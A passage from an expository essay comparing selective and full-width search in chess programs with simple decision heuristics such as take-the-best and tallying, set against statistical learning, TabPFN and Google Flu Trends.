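Suppose a selective program keeps 5 of the 30 legal moves in each position. A search of six half-moves (three by each side) then ends in 5^6, or 15,625, positions instead of 30^6, or 729 million. If the selective program could also reach 729 million final positions, it could search 12 half-moves ahead, twice as far.

The program gains from that depth only if its filter keeps the important moves. Let q be the probability that the filter keeps the best move in a given position, and assume that its errors are independent. The filter then keeps every move in a line of 12 best half-moves with probability q^12. The program also chooses about 40 moves of its own in a game, and it discards the best one at least once with probability 1 − q^40.

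| Chance of keeping the best move (q) | Chance that a 12-half-move line survives | Chance of discarding a best move at least once in 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 99% |
| 95% | 54% | 87% |
| 99% | 89% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 4% |

A filter that is right 95% of the time sounds good, yet it would lose the correct line nearly half the time. The damage is often smaller than this, because the second-best move may be almost as good. What matters is how much a mistake costs compared with what the extra depth gains. If e is the chance that the filter spoils a search, G the average gain when it doesn't and L the average loss when it does, selection pays only if

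(1 − e) × G > e × L, or e < G / (G + L)

Suppose the extra depth is worth a tenth of a pawn per move on average, while a spoiled search loses a knight, or three pawns. Then e must be below 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. Over 12 half-moves, this means the filter can drop the needed move only about once in 370 positions. A rough human rule of thumb is unlikely to be that reliable.

The same rule of thumb is much safer if it only decides the order in which a program examines the moves, because a method called alpha-beta can then skip parts of the tree that cannot change the result. In Shannon's small example, the first move examined for White guarantees a score of +1. Once the program finds a reply to the second that leaves White below +1, it can ignore the other replies, since White will not choose that move anyway. If the best moves are examined first, alpha-beta reduces the 729 million final positions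 to about 54,000 and still gives the same answer as the full search. Poor ordering slows the program but never makes it miss a move within its search depth. A selective program can also use alpha-beta and still search deeper, but the method made it practical to check every move far enough ahead to catch simple mistakes.

### The return to searching every move

Selective programs dominated until the 1970s. TECH, which James Gillogly wrote as a baseline for judging other programs, was one of the exceptions. It searched every move to a set depth and counted only the pieces at the end. Gillogly found that it often had a hopeless position before any captures, so he had it spend about 5% of its time using chess knowledge to order its initial moves. It was runner-up in the second United States computer championship, ahead of programs with far more elaborate scoring.

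Rushton and Marsland nevertheless expected that programs relying on scoring formulas to limit the search would fall short of master strength. They compared such a program to a girl lost in a cornfield who examines the stalks around her when she needs to rise above them to see which way to go. They thought goals would give a program that sense of direction. They acknowledged that TECH's result called for more study.

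The Northwestern University program Chess is the clearest example of the change from selective to full-width search. Up to version 3.6, it used a simple scoring formula to pick the best few moves in each position and searched only those. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes the program's developers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, on why they rewrote it in 1973. Their move filter had "sounded plausible enough", but they had grown deeply dissatisfied with it. They replaced it with full-width search, although this looked like the more primitive method.

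The new version won that year's North American championship within months, with little testing, and a later one became world champion in 1977. These titles alone don't show that full-width search was better. *Chess 4.5* (Slate and Atkin, 1988) reports that the program had already won the national title in 1970, 1971 and 1972, when it was still selective, and that it came second in 1974, after the change. The rewrite also made the code better organised, and later versions stored positions they had already analysed and deepened their searches in stages. The adoption of full-width search by so many other programmers is stronger evidence for the method. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* attributes this general shift to faster machines and more efficient algorithms. Under bounded optimality, the best program depends on the machine, so faster machines can change which program is best.

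### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue took full-width search furthest, beating the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built it, report in *Deep Blue* that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives a rounder figure of 200 million, compared with 2 a second for a person. The figure for a person seems high, since a hundred positions in a 15-minute analysis is one every nine seconds.

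Deep Blue departed from a pure type A design by following forcing lines much further than others, after searching every line to a minimum depth to guard against simple errors. Its scoring formula had about 8,000 features, and its designers set many of the feature values by hand with advice from grandmasters. Human knowledge therefore still helped the program judge positions, but no longer determined which moves it could ignore at the start.

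DeepMind's AlphaZero made the search highly selective again. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* that it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, examined about 60 million. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

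The program learned what to look at by playing against itself, starting from the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces two things, an estimate of the result and a probability for each legal move. The search then repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and C controls how much the search explores. In an invented example with C = 1 and N = 100, a favoured move with P = 0.5, Q = 0.10 and n = 60 scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18. An untried move with P = 0.02 and a starting Q of 0 scores 0.02 × 10/1, or 0.20, so the search tries it next. AlphaZero therefore delays searching an unpromising move without ruling it out permanently,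 which reduces the danger that Shannon described. This is a form of metareasoning, since the program repeatedly chooses which computation to do next.

After each self-play search, training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search visited most. The network thus learns to immediately suggest moves that a longer search would have selected. Its role is similar to that of experience for de Groot's masters, although that doesn't show that people learn or recognise positions in the same way.

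The thousandfold gap in positions searched overstates the saving in computation. Scoring a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than using a conventional formula, and AlphaZero used four specialised processors in the match while Stockfish ran on ordinary ones. The comparison shows that AlphaZero got more from each position, but not that it used less computing power overall.

Some later networks play well with no explicit search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network on 10 million human games, using about 15 billion scores that Stockfish had given to the available moves. The network rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without looking at any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.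 Later in 2024, Monroe and Chalmers reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that a different design matched networks of this kind with a thirtieth of the computation. The network of Ruoss and colleagues still depends on search, because Stockfish had to search to produce the scores, but this heavy computation happens before the decision, as in Lieder and Griffiths's reply to Simon.

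### The bitter lesson and what survived it

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error), used chess as his first example in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a large margin, because the price of computation keeps falling. Researchers usually plan as if their machines will stay the same, in which case using human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

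Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding into a system, which helps in the short term and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. He calls the lesson bitter because the method that succeeds is not the one the researchers had hoped for. He concludes that designers should build in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries people have already made.

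The history of computer chess supports him on the hand-written rules. Later programs dropped the 1958 program's goals and Northwestern's move filter. Stockfish kept a hand-written scoring formula for years, but its developers added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the old formula in 2024.

Chess programs still search selectively. Today's Stockfish searches unpromising moves less deeply and skips some of them. Programmers wrote these rules by hand, but they keep a change only if it wins enough test games, whether or not it resembles human play. Under many of these rules, the program searches a move again in full if a brief search shows that it is better than expected. AlphaZero instead uses a learned guide to choose which moves to search. This is consistent with Sutton's view that search and learning are the two methods that make the best use of growing computation, since AlphaZero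 combines them. But it counts against reading his essay as advice to search everything. Even at 126 million positions a second, a program can examine only a tiny fraction of the 10^120 possible games, and it will look further ahead if it concentrates on better lines.

Shannon had already drawn much the same distinction in 1950. He argued that a chess strategy should suit the computer rather than be designed "in our own image". Computers were fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, so he thought they should calculate more than a person does while still being somewhat selective. Learned networks have since made machines good at recognising promising moves, and by Shannon's reasoning this improvement justifies a narrower search.

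### What one game can show

Chess suits heavy computation unusually well. The rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, so a program can work out the exact position that follows any sequence of moves. It can also easily play millions of practice games and learn the result of each one with certainty. Gigerenzer claims that complex algorithms do best in stable worlds. On that view, human rules of thumb should lose at chess, so their defeat there is weak evidence of how they would do in a changing environment.

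In their 1964 paper, Newell and Simon used chess programs to study how people think, and a program can be a useful model of a player even if it loses. They concluded that programs searching thousands of positions almost certainly worked quite differently from people. By that standard, the stronger programs of the 1970s were worse models of human players.

In any search, as in chess, a filter that discards options is worth using only if its mistakes are rare or minor enough compared with the effort it saves. Mistakes are serious in chess because an opponent is looking for them. A delivery company that overlooks the best route usually loses only a few minutes, so it could accept a much rougher filter. Training a filter as AlphaZero's designers did is harder outside games because it requires an accurate simulator or many past cases with known results.

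## Take-the-best and equal weights against statistical learning

A program that predicts which of two schools will have more dropouts has only past cases to learn from, whereas a chess program has the exact rules of its game. With few cases, the dropout program may badly misjudge how much each cue matters. Gigerenzer's group argues that in such conditions take-the-best and tallying can predict better than statistical methods that use all the data, even when computation is unlimited. If so, these heuristics could help machines without human limits on memory and speed.

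### Two cities and four cues

Take-the-best ranks cues by their validity, which is the share of a cue's inferences that are correct:

validity = correct inferences / (correct inferences + wrong inferences)

Suppose a researcher has records of 100 pairs of cities. In 40 of the pairs, only one city has a team in the top football league, and that city is the larger one 36 times. The validity of having a team as a cue to size is therefore 36/40, or 0.90. The calculation leaves out the other 60 pairs because the cue doesn't distinguish between the cities in them.

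To compare two new cities, take-the-best runs these steps:

1. Look up the most valid cue not yet used.
2. If it has the same value for both cities, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, pick the city that the cue favours and stop.

If no cue separates the cities, the program guesses. Tallying looks up every cue and picks the city with more of them in its favour, or guesses if there is a tie. It requires the direction of each cue (whether having a football team points to a larger or a smaller city) but not its validity.

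In this invented example the two rules disagree:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-league football team | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| State capital | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| University | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| Intercity station | 0.70 | No | Yes |

Take-the-best picks city A after one cue. Tallying picks city B by three cues to one.

Which answer is better depends on how the cues are related. If each cue is independent evidence, a cue with validity v multiplies the odds by v/(1 − v). The football team multiplies the odds for A by 9. The other three cues multiply the odds for B by 4, 3 and 2.33, for a combined factor of 28, so B is larger with a probability of 28/37, about 76%. But state capitals may nearly always have universities and stations, so the three cues would partly repeat one another and might be worth little more than the best of them. A would then be the better guess,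 at odds of about 9 to 4.

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews results on take-the-best for independent and correlated cues. With independent cues, take-the-best is optimal if the odds of each cue exceed the product of the odds of all the cues after it. Simulations and experiments also suggest it does well when the cues are highly correlated.

### When a simple rule matches a weighted sum

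A linear model gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights in favour of each city. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the four cues, A scores 8 and B scores 7, so the model agrees with take-the-best. It would agree for any pair of cities, because each weight exceeds the sum of those after it (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, for example). Researchers call such weights noncompensatory. With weights of 5, 4, 2 and 1, B would win by 7 to 5. Noncompensatory weights guarantee agreement only for yes-or-no cues, because large differences on later numerical cues could outweigh a tiny difference on an earlier one.

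Take-the-best, tallying and the linear model also agree when one option dominates another, meaning that at least one cue favours it and none counts against it. All three then choose the dominant option whatever the exact weights, provided that they use the same cue directions.

Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition that also uses the order of the weights. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, explains it with two piles of coins. One holds 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other holds 3, 5 and 1. The first pile has fewer fifty-cent coins, so it doesn't dominate. But counting from the most valuable coins down, its running total is always higher, with 6 against 3, then 10 against 8, then 12 against 9. The order of the coins' values is therefore enough to tell that the first pile is worth more. When cumulative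 dominance holds, the three rules make the same choice, except that tallying may find a tie. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, had already used the idea to analyse a related rule that eliminates options one attribute at a time.

Şimşek measured how common these conditions are in 51 natural datasets, on subjects from biology to sport, with 12 to 601 objects each. She fitted a linear model to each dataset in its original form and again with every numerical cue split at the median into "high" and "low". In the split data, one option dominated or matched the other in an average of 51% of pairs, and cumulative dominance held in 87%. In the original data, the figures were 25% and 58%.

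Noncompensatory weights were much rarer. On average, only 17% of the models fitted to a split dataset had them, and in 32 of the datasets fewer than 1% did. Yet the first cue that separated two options favoured the same option as the full linear model in 93% of pairs. This can happen with compensatory weights such as 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours A, each of the other three can favour A, favour B or be tied, which makes 27 patterns. B scores higher in only two of them and draws in two more. An engineer would therefore often be wrong to reject take-the-best because the weights are compensatory.

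However, the linear model was right in 79% of pairs on average with the original numbers but only 74% with the split data. A test that first reduces every cue to "high" or "low" removes information that a statistical method could have used.

### Tests on natural datasets

In the 1970s, Robin Dawes and other psychologists found that linear models with equal weights could predict almost as well as models with weights fitted by multiple regression, the standard method, and sometimes better. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a larger comparison on 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They split numerical cues at the median, fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half.

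| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the old cases, but its accuracy fell nine points on the new ones. Much of take-the-best's accuracy comes from the order of its cues, since the same procedure with a random order did worst (last row).

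Ordinary regression is a fairly weak rival, and other researchers soon tried stronger ones. Chater and colleagues used the German city data to compare take-the-best with a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that predict from similar past cases. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when they were all trained on up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they were trained on more. However, Chater and colleagues tested each method on all the cities, including those it had trained on, which rewards memorising. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size. He found similar results in most of the 20 datasets.

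Gigerenzer and Brighton trace this result to how take-the-best orders its cues. A greedy version places the most valid cue first, then measures the validity of the remaining cues only on the pairs the first left undecided. This version accounts for overlap between cues and fits old cases better, as Schmitt and Martignon proved. On new German cities, though, it did worse than the plain version and about as well as the more complex methods.

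In the largest test, the simple rules did slightly worse than the statistical methods. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 datasets and kept numerical cues as numbers. Each method was trained on half of the objects and tested on pairs from the other half. Logistic regression, which fits weights to predict a yes-or-no outcome, was right in 74.7% of pairs, and the decision-tree program CART in 74.6%. Among the simple rules, take-the-best was right in 74.3%, always using the same single cue in 73.4%, and tallying in 72.5%. The greedy cue order was better than the plain one in only four datasets and worse in 35.

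Tallying did much better with very little data. Şimşek and Buckmann also increased the training set one pair at a time, never reusing an object, and tallying was generally the most accurate method in the early stages. It only has to learn the direction of each cue, which takes few examples. Suppose a cue points the right way in 80% of pairs. After one training pair, the learner has an 80% chance of having learned the right direction, so its chance of deciding a new pair correctly with this cue is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After three pairs it is 74%, close to the maximum of 80%.

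Smaller studies support the same conclusion but also show that take-the-best can be improved. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, found that a version that learns probabilities for the cue orders beat logistic regression on three datasets. On the fourth, which had the most cases, it did better only with the smallest training set. Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder (2016), in *Simple Trees in Complex Forests*, had a program generate many take-the-best rules and combine their predictions by vote. On the German cities, the vote was more accurate than the ordinary rule, which was more accurate than CART. A computer can easily run such a vote, but the method loses much of the frugality that made the rule attractive as a model of people.

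### Short trees for finding software defects

Take-the-best compares two options, while a related rule, the fast-and-frugal tree, sorts cases into two groups with a short series of yes-or-no questions. At least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision, so the whole tree fits in a few lines that a person can read.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, used such trees to predict which classes (units of program code) in ten Java projects contained defects. One of their trees predicts no defects in any class that depends on four or fewer others. It then predicts defects in any remaining class that can call more than 32 methods, and uses two more questions to classify the rest. For each project, a program built four-question trees with all 16 possible patterns of exits and kept the one that did best on earlier releases.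 The researchers then tested that tree on a later release, as a developer would have to use it.

They scored the trees partly on recall, the share of defective classes found, and the false alarm rate, the share of sound classes wrongly flagged:

distance from perfect = √(((1 − recall)² + false alarm rate²) / 2)

With a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.3, the distance is about 0.25. Another score measured how many defects programmers would find if they inspected the code in the model's order. With few exceptions, the trees did better on both scores than four standard methods, including logistic regression and a support vector machine. The trees were also used to predict how long it would take to close reported issues in eight GitHub projects, and they did better than all the rival methods in 43 of 56 tests.

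These results don't show that short trees would do better if every method were trained for the same objective. The program chose each tree using the measure that the researchers later used for testing, while the other methods were trained for different objectives. A fairer comparison would tune the other methods to that measure too. In some projects, the scores also rest on very few cases. About 99% of the 909 classes in one test release were defective, which leaves roughly ten non-defective classes for measuring false alarms.

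The trees still have a practical advantage, because a developer can see why the program flagged a class and dispute the result. They also lost little accuracy when the researchers restricted them to the quarter of code measurements that changed most often between releases, which are the ones developers are most likely to be able to act on.

### Why ignoring data can reduce error

Imagine training the same method on many different samples of the same size. The method's bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. Its variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. For numerical predictions with squared errors,

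total error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part of the error that no method can predict. The rest is squared bias plus variance. Suppose a flexible method has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9, while a rigid one has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Excluding noise, the flexible method's error is 9 and the rigid method's is 4 + 1 = 5. If ten times as much data cuts both variances to a tenth, the flexible method has the smaller error, at 0.9 against 4.1.

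Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More complex curves fitted the sampled days more closely, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. Curves more complex than that predicted worse because they also fitted chance variation in the sample.

Take-the-best's advantage over the flexible methods must come from lower variance rather than lower bias, because those methods can give any set of answers that it can. It ignores the correlations between cues, which are hard to estimate from a few cases, so errors in those estimates don't affect its predictions. Ignoring correlations doesn't always help. In an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory weights, take-the-best had no bias, but the greedy version beat it by having less variance. So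 even when noncompensatory weights guarantee that take-the-best agrees with the right linear model, another method can predict better from a small sample.

Early research suggested that tallying, which weights all cues equally, does well when a linear model explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there are at most ten objects for each cue, and when the cues are correlated. An engineer can check these conditions.

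Equal weights have also done well in finance. The 1/N rule divides money equally among N investments and needs no past data. DeMiguel and colleagues compared it with 14 optimising models on seven investment problems, giving the models ten years of returns to learn from before each monthly decision. No optimising model consistently earned better returns than the 1/N rule. The rule ranked first on one measure of return adjusted for risk, second on how little trading it required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which divides return above a safe rate by its variability.

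### Heuristics as extreme priors

A method can reduce its variance by ignoring some of the data, but it can also do so by giving the data less weight. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, show how the two are connected. They start from ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise

squared prediction error + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

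When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, which is equivalent to a stronger prior belief that they are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of every cue is known. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratio between any two of them approaches 1. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect a choice (two weights of 0.001 lead to the same choices as two weights of 1), so the result is tallying.

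The researchers reach take-the-best with a different prior, which limits how far the model can use correlations between cues. At the extreme, each cue's strength depends only on its own validity. The model is then identical to take-the-best if the strongest cue that separates the options decides alone. The prior accounts for the order of the cues, but the researchers add that decision rule themselves.

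A range of models with moderately strong priors lies between each heuristic and ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues tested both ranges on the 20 datasets from 1999. In the range that leads to tallying, a moderate prior predicted best in every dataset at every training size tested (10, 20 and 115 pairs). In the range that includes take-the-best, a moderate prior also predicted best in all 20 datasets. They conclude that heuristics succeed because the heuristics are close to a suitable prior, and that discarding information is never the best solution in principle. In the house-price data, take-the-best predicted better than ordinary regression with 20 training pairs but worse with 100.

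One weakness of the test is that the researchers divided pairs at random, so the same house could appear in both training and test pairs. The test also shows only that a better prior existed in each dataset, but a designer has to choose the prior's strength without seeing the test results. Şimşek's 2013 study suggests that designers can often do this. She set the strength of a similar penalty using the training data alone, which improved accuracy in most datasets. The average gain was only about 1% with numerical cues and half that with split cues, but it was far larger in some datasets.

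This weakens the case for a machine using take-the-best or equal weights unchanged. People may find a moderate prior too hard to compute, but a computer can fit one to a small dataset almost instantly. A program can still use a heuristic as the point towards which it pulls its weights, and researchers have used equal weights this way to help a program learn Tetris.

### Models with more parameters than data

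Many neural networks predict new cases well even though they have more adjustable parameters than training cases and fit those cases exactly. Bias and variance seem to imply that such large models should predict badly. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they named double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as with the London temperatures. The error peaks roughly where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Beyond that point it can fall again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

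Extra parameters can be harmless. Suppose two cues always occur together, and the data require only that their weights add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0 fit exactly, as do 10 and −8, or 1 and 1. If the training method selects the solution with the smallest sum of squares, it arrives at 1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2, compared with 4 and 164 for the others. In this case the method produces equal weights even though nothing in it requires them. A model with just enough parameters to fit the data exactly may have only solutions with large weights, like 10 and −8, while a much larger model also has solutions with small weights, and common training methods tend to find these.

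Double descent is therefore consistent with the formula for total error. It shows that the number of parameters predicts variance poorly, because the training method also restricts what a model learns. This undermines a general argument for simple rules but doesn't change the test results for take-the-best.

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between two kinds of simplicity. A model can be simple because it has few meaningful parts, or because it is compatible with few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions. Simplifying helps prediction when the assumptions behind it are reliable and hurts when they are wrong, so the paper rejects simplicity as a universal guide. Gigerenzer, one of its authors, had already held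 that a heuristic's success depends on its environment, so the paper is less of a reversal for him than it may appear.

The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham’s razor* (2025) cites ChatGPT and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as complex models that have outperformed simpler ones. Both learned from enormous amounts of data, so their success is weak evidence about how complex models perform on a table with 30 rows, where take-the-best and tallying have their best results.

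### Pretrained models for small tables

TabPFN is a more direct challenge, because its developers designed it for small tables. It is a neural network that learns to make predictions from a table before it sees any real one. *TabClustPFN* (2026) describes its training on about 130 million artificial datasets, which a program generated from random networks of causes and effects. Given a new table D with known outcomes and a new case x, TabPFN approximates

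p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, π) × p(π | D)

Here y is the outcome to predict, π is a process that might have produced the table, and the sum (strictly, an integral) runs over all such processes. Suppose there are only two, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 given the table, and that "yes" has a probability of 0.7 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The combined probability of "yes" is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

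The network does this in a single pass, without adjusting its parameters to the new table. *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains that the original design suits only small datasets because its computation grows with the square of the number of rows. Later versions raised the limit. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the second version handled 10,000 rows and was the first model of its type to beat carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, had been the usual choice for tables for decades, but pretrained models are now the most accurate method on small and medium-sized benchmarks. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced another version, and *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) lists competing models such as TabICLv2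 and Google's TabFM.

TabPFN has a strong but finite prior, in the terms of Parpart and colleagues. It favours some relationships over others before it is given a real table, which limits its variance, and it can still use correlations when the data support them. Like a heuristic, it relies on its assumptions fitting the environment. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) concludes that the choice of artificial datasets determines the quality of such a model. The advantage may disappear if a real table looks nothing like those datasets.

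No published study seems to compare TabPFN or its successors with take-the-best or tallying. These models have beaten boosted trees, so they would probably also beat the heuristics on tables with hundreds of rows. The outcome is harder to predict with fewer than ten training pairs, because tallying is at its best there and the standard benchmarks don't test such small samples. Şimşek and Buckmann's 63 datasets would suit a direct test that kept the original numbers and gave each method the same training pairs.

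When every cue costs money, as with medical tests, choosing between methods depends on the cost of cues as well as accuracy. In the 1999 datasets, take-the-best used 5.3 fewer cues per decision than a method that uses them all. If looking up a cue costs a hundredth of what a correct answer is worth, a model that uses every cue has to be right 5.3 percentage points more often than take-the-best to offset the extra cost.

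## Predicting flu from one data point

Most tests of take-the-best and tallying drew their training and test cases from the same population, but a flu forecaster has to predict a season that may not resemble any in the records. Gigerenzer thinks human rules can help machines most in tasks like this, and his main example is a rule that uses only last week's flu figure.

### Stable and uncertain worlds

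Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, proposes using what psychologists know about human thinking and social organisation to design algorithms. He leaves out the biology of the brain, which has already influenced neural networks. One precedent he gives is the work of the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who had to produce new mathematical tables after the French Revolution. Prony had a few mathematicians devise the formulas and 70 to 80 unskilled workers do the adding and multiplying. This division of labour inspired Charles Babbage's mechanical computers.

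Simon's work on chess programs was an early attempt at this, but Gigerenzer thinks Simon was wrong to choose chess, which is a stable world. Gigerenzer relies on Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, as in a lottery, the chooser knows every possible outcome and its probability. Under uncertainty, some outcomes are unknown or the situation can change in unexpected ways. Gigerenzer's stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He expects simple rules based on human psychology to do well under uncertainty.

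He illustrates the difference with a parent who has to decide whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday a neighbour reported that a crocodile had eaten her child in the river. Adding this case barely changes the statistics, which still show fewer accidents in the river than in trees. But the crocodile is probably still there, so the parent should ignore the old record and act on the latest news.

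The principle is hard to test because it includes no measure of stability. If a complex method wins, a defender can always say the world was stable enough. Flu is a fairer test because Gigerenzer committed to calling it unstable. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, he also says the principle covers "all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future", including those much larger than the one Google used for flu.

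### The rise and fall of Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers on how many of their patients have flu-like symptoms. It publishes each week's figure six days after the week ends. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches to estimate the current week's figure without that delay.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google Flu Trends predicted the share of doctor visits that were flu-related. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and added them up with weights. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on 2007 and 2008, when its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But a high correlation doesn't rule out large errors. For example,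 predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each prediction is too low by 10.

Swine flu broke out in spring 2009, and the model underestimated it for months. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

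### The recency rule

Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a rule that predicts this week's share of flu-related visits to be the same as last week's:

p(t) = o(t − 1)

Here p(t) is the prediction for week t and o(t − 1) is the CDC's figure for the week before, which becomes available on the Friday of week t. They scored each method by its mean absolute error, the average size of its mistakes regardless of direction. If the share goes from 2.0% to 2.3% and then to 2.1%, the rule is wrong by 0.3 and then 0.2 percentage points, so its mean absolute error is 0.25 percentage points.

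The test covered every week for which Google had published a prediction, from March 2007 to August 2015. The researchers included a linear regression that used the same single figure as the recency rule, with two parameters updated every week. They also included a forecast of zero flu every week.

| Method | Error on final CDC figures (percentage points) | Error on initial CDC figures (percentage points) |
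|---|---|---|
| Recency rule | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Two-parameter regression | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.80 | 1.94 |

Google's average error on the final figures was nearly twice that of the recency rule. The rule was also more accurate in most weeks in each of the ten regions of the United States. Leaving out the period before Google's first update made almost no difference, so the swine flu outbreak alone does not explain the result.

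The column for initial figures is closer to what a forecaster would have seen, because CDC revises each week's figure as late reports arrive and only a provisional number exists that Friday. A rule that copies the last number repeats any mistake in it. With the initial figures, Google's error was about 1.6 times that of the recency rule, down from 1.9 times. The regression had a lower average error than the recency rule but did worse on a measure based on the median. Even the forecast of zero has a larger error in this column, probably because the initial figures are missing for many quiet summer weeks.

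This was an out-of-population test, because Google's model had to predict years that differed from those in its training data. An out-of-sample test that split the weeks from all the years at random would have put some swine flu weeks in the training set, and the model might have looked much better.

### Why Google's errors were larger

Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe three problems with Google's flu model. It had learned from years in which flu was high in winter and low in summer, so it could not predict an outbreak that peaked at another time. Its first two versions also became less accurate the longer they were in use. Many people searched for flu because they had seen it in the news, and the model could not distinguish their searches from those of people who were ill.

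None of this affects a rule that only copies last week's figure. The rule also has no parameters to estimate, so it has no variance in the sense used for take-the-best. It is a week late for every rise and fall, but it works because the share of flu-related visits usually changes little from week to week.

Simplicity alone does not make a rule accurate. The researchers also tried a seasonal version of the rule, which copies the figure from the same time last year. It also uses a single data point, but its error was 0.73, almost twice Google's. Using a more recent data point helped the recency rule.

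The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how much each factor contributed, partly because Google kept its algorithm secret.

### Four commentaries and a rule for trends

In one of four commentaries on the paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Castle supported part of its argument with a mathematical model of a series whose average shifts without the forecaster noticing. In the period after the shift, the recency rule is right on average, while the model that would have been best without the shift is biased. Suppose the average jumps from 2 to 4, and the older model predicts the midpoint between the latest observation and the old average. Both methods miss the jump itself, but after one observation of 4, the recency rule predicts 4 and the older model predicts 3.

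Goodwin stressed the need for tests on new data. Moss worried about how well recency would work over longer periods. Like Ben Taieb and Taylor, Moss suggested averaging several models so that their errors partly cancel. Ben Taieb and Taylor also wanted forecasts to show how uncertain they are, which the recency rule does not do. They thought machine-learning models trained on many datasets at once might beat simple rules even in changing conditions.

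In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that this last idea deserved testing, but doubted that averaging could cope with unexpected shocks. They also tested a formula that Green had proposed for taking trends into account:

p(t) = o(t − 1) + a × (o(t − 1) − o(t − 2))

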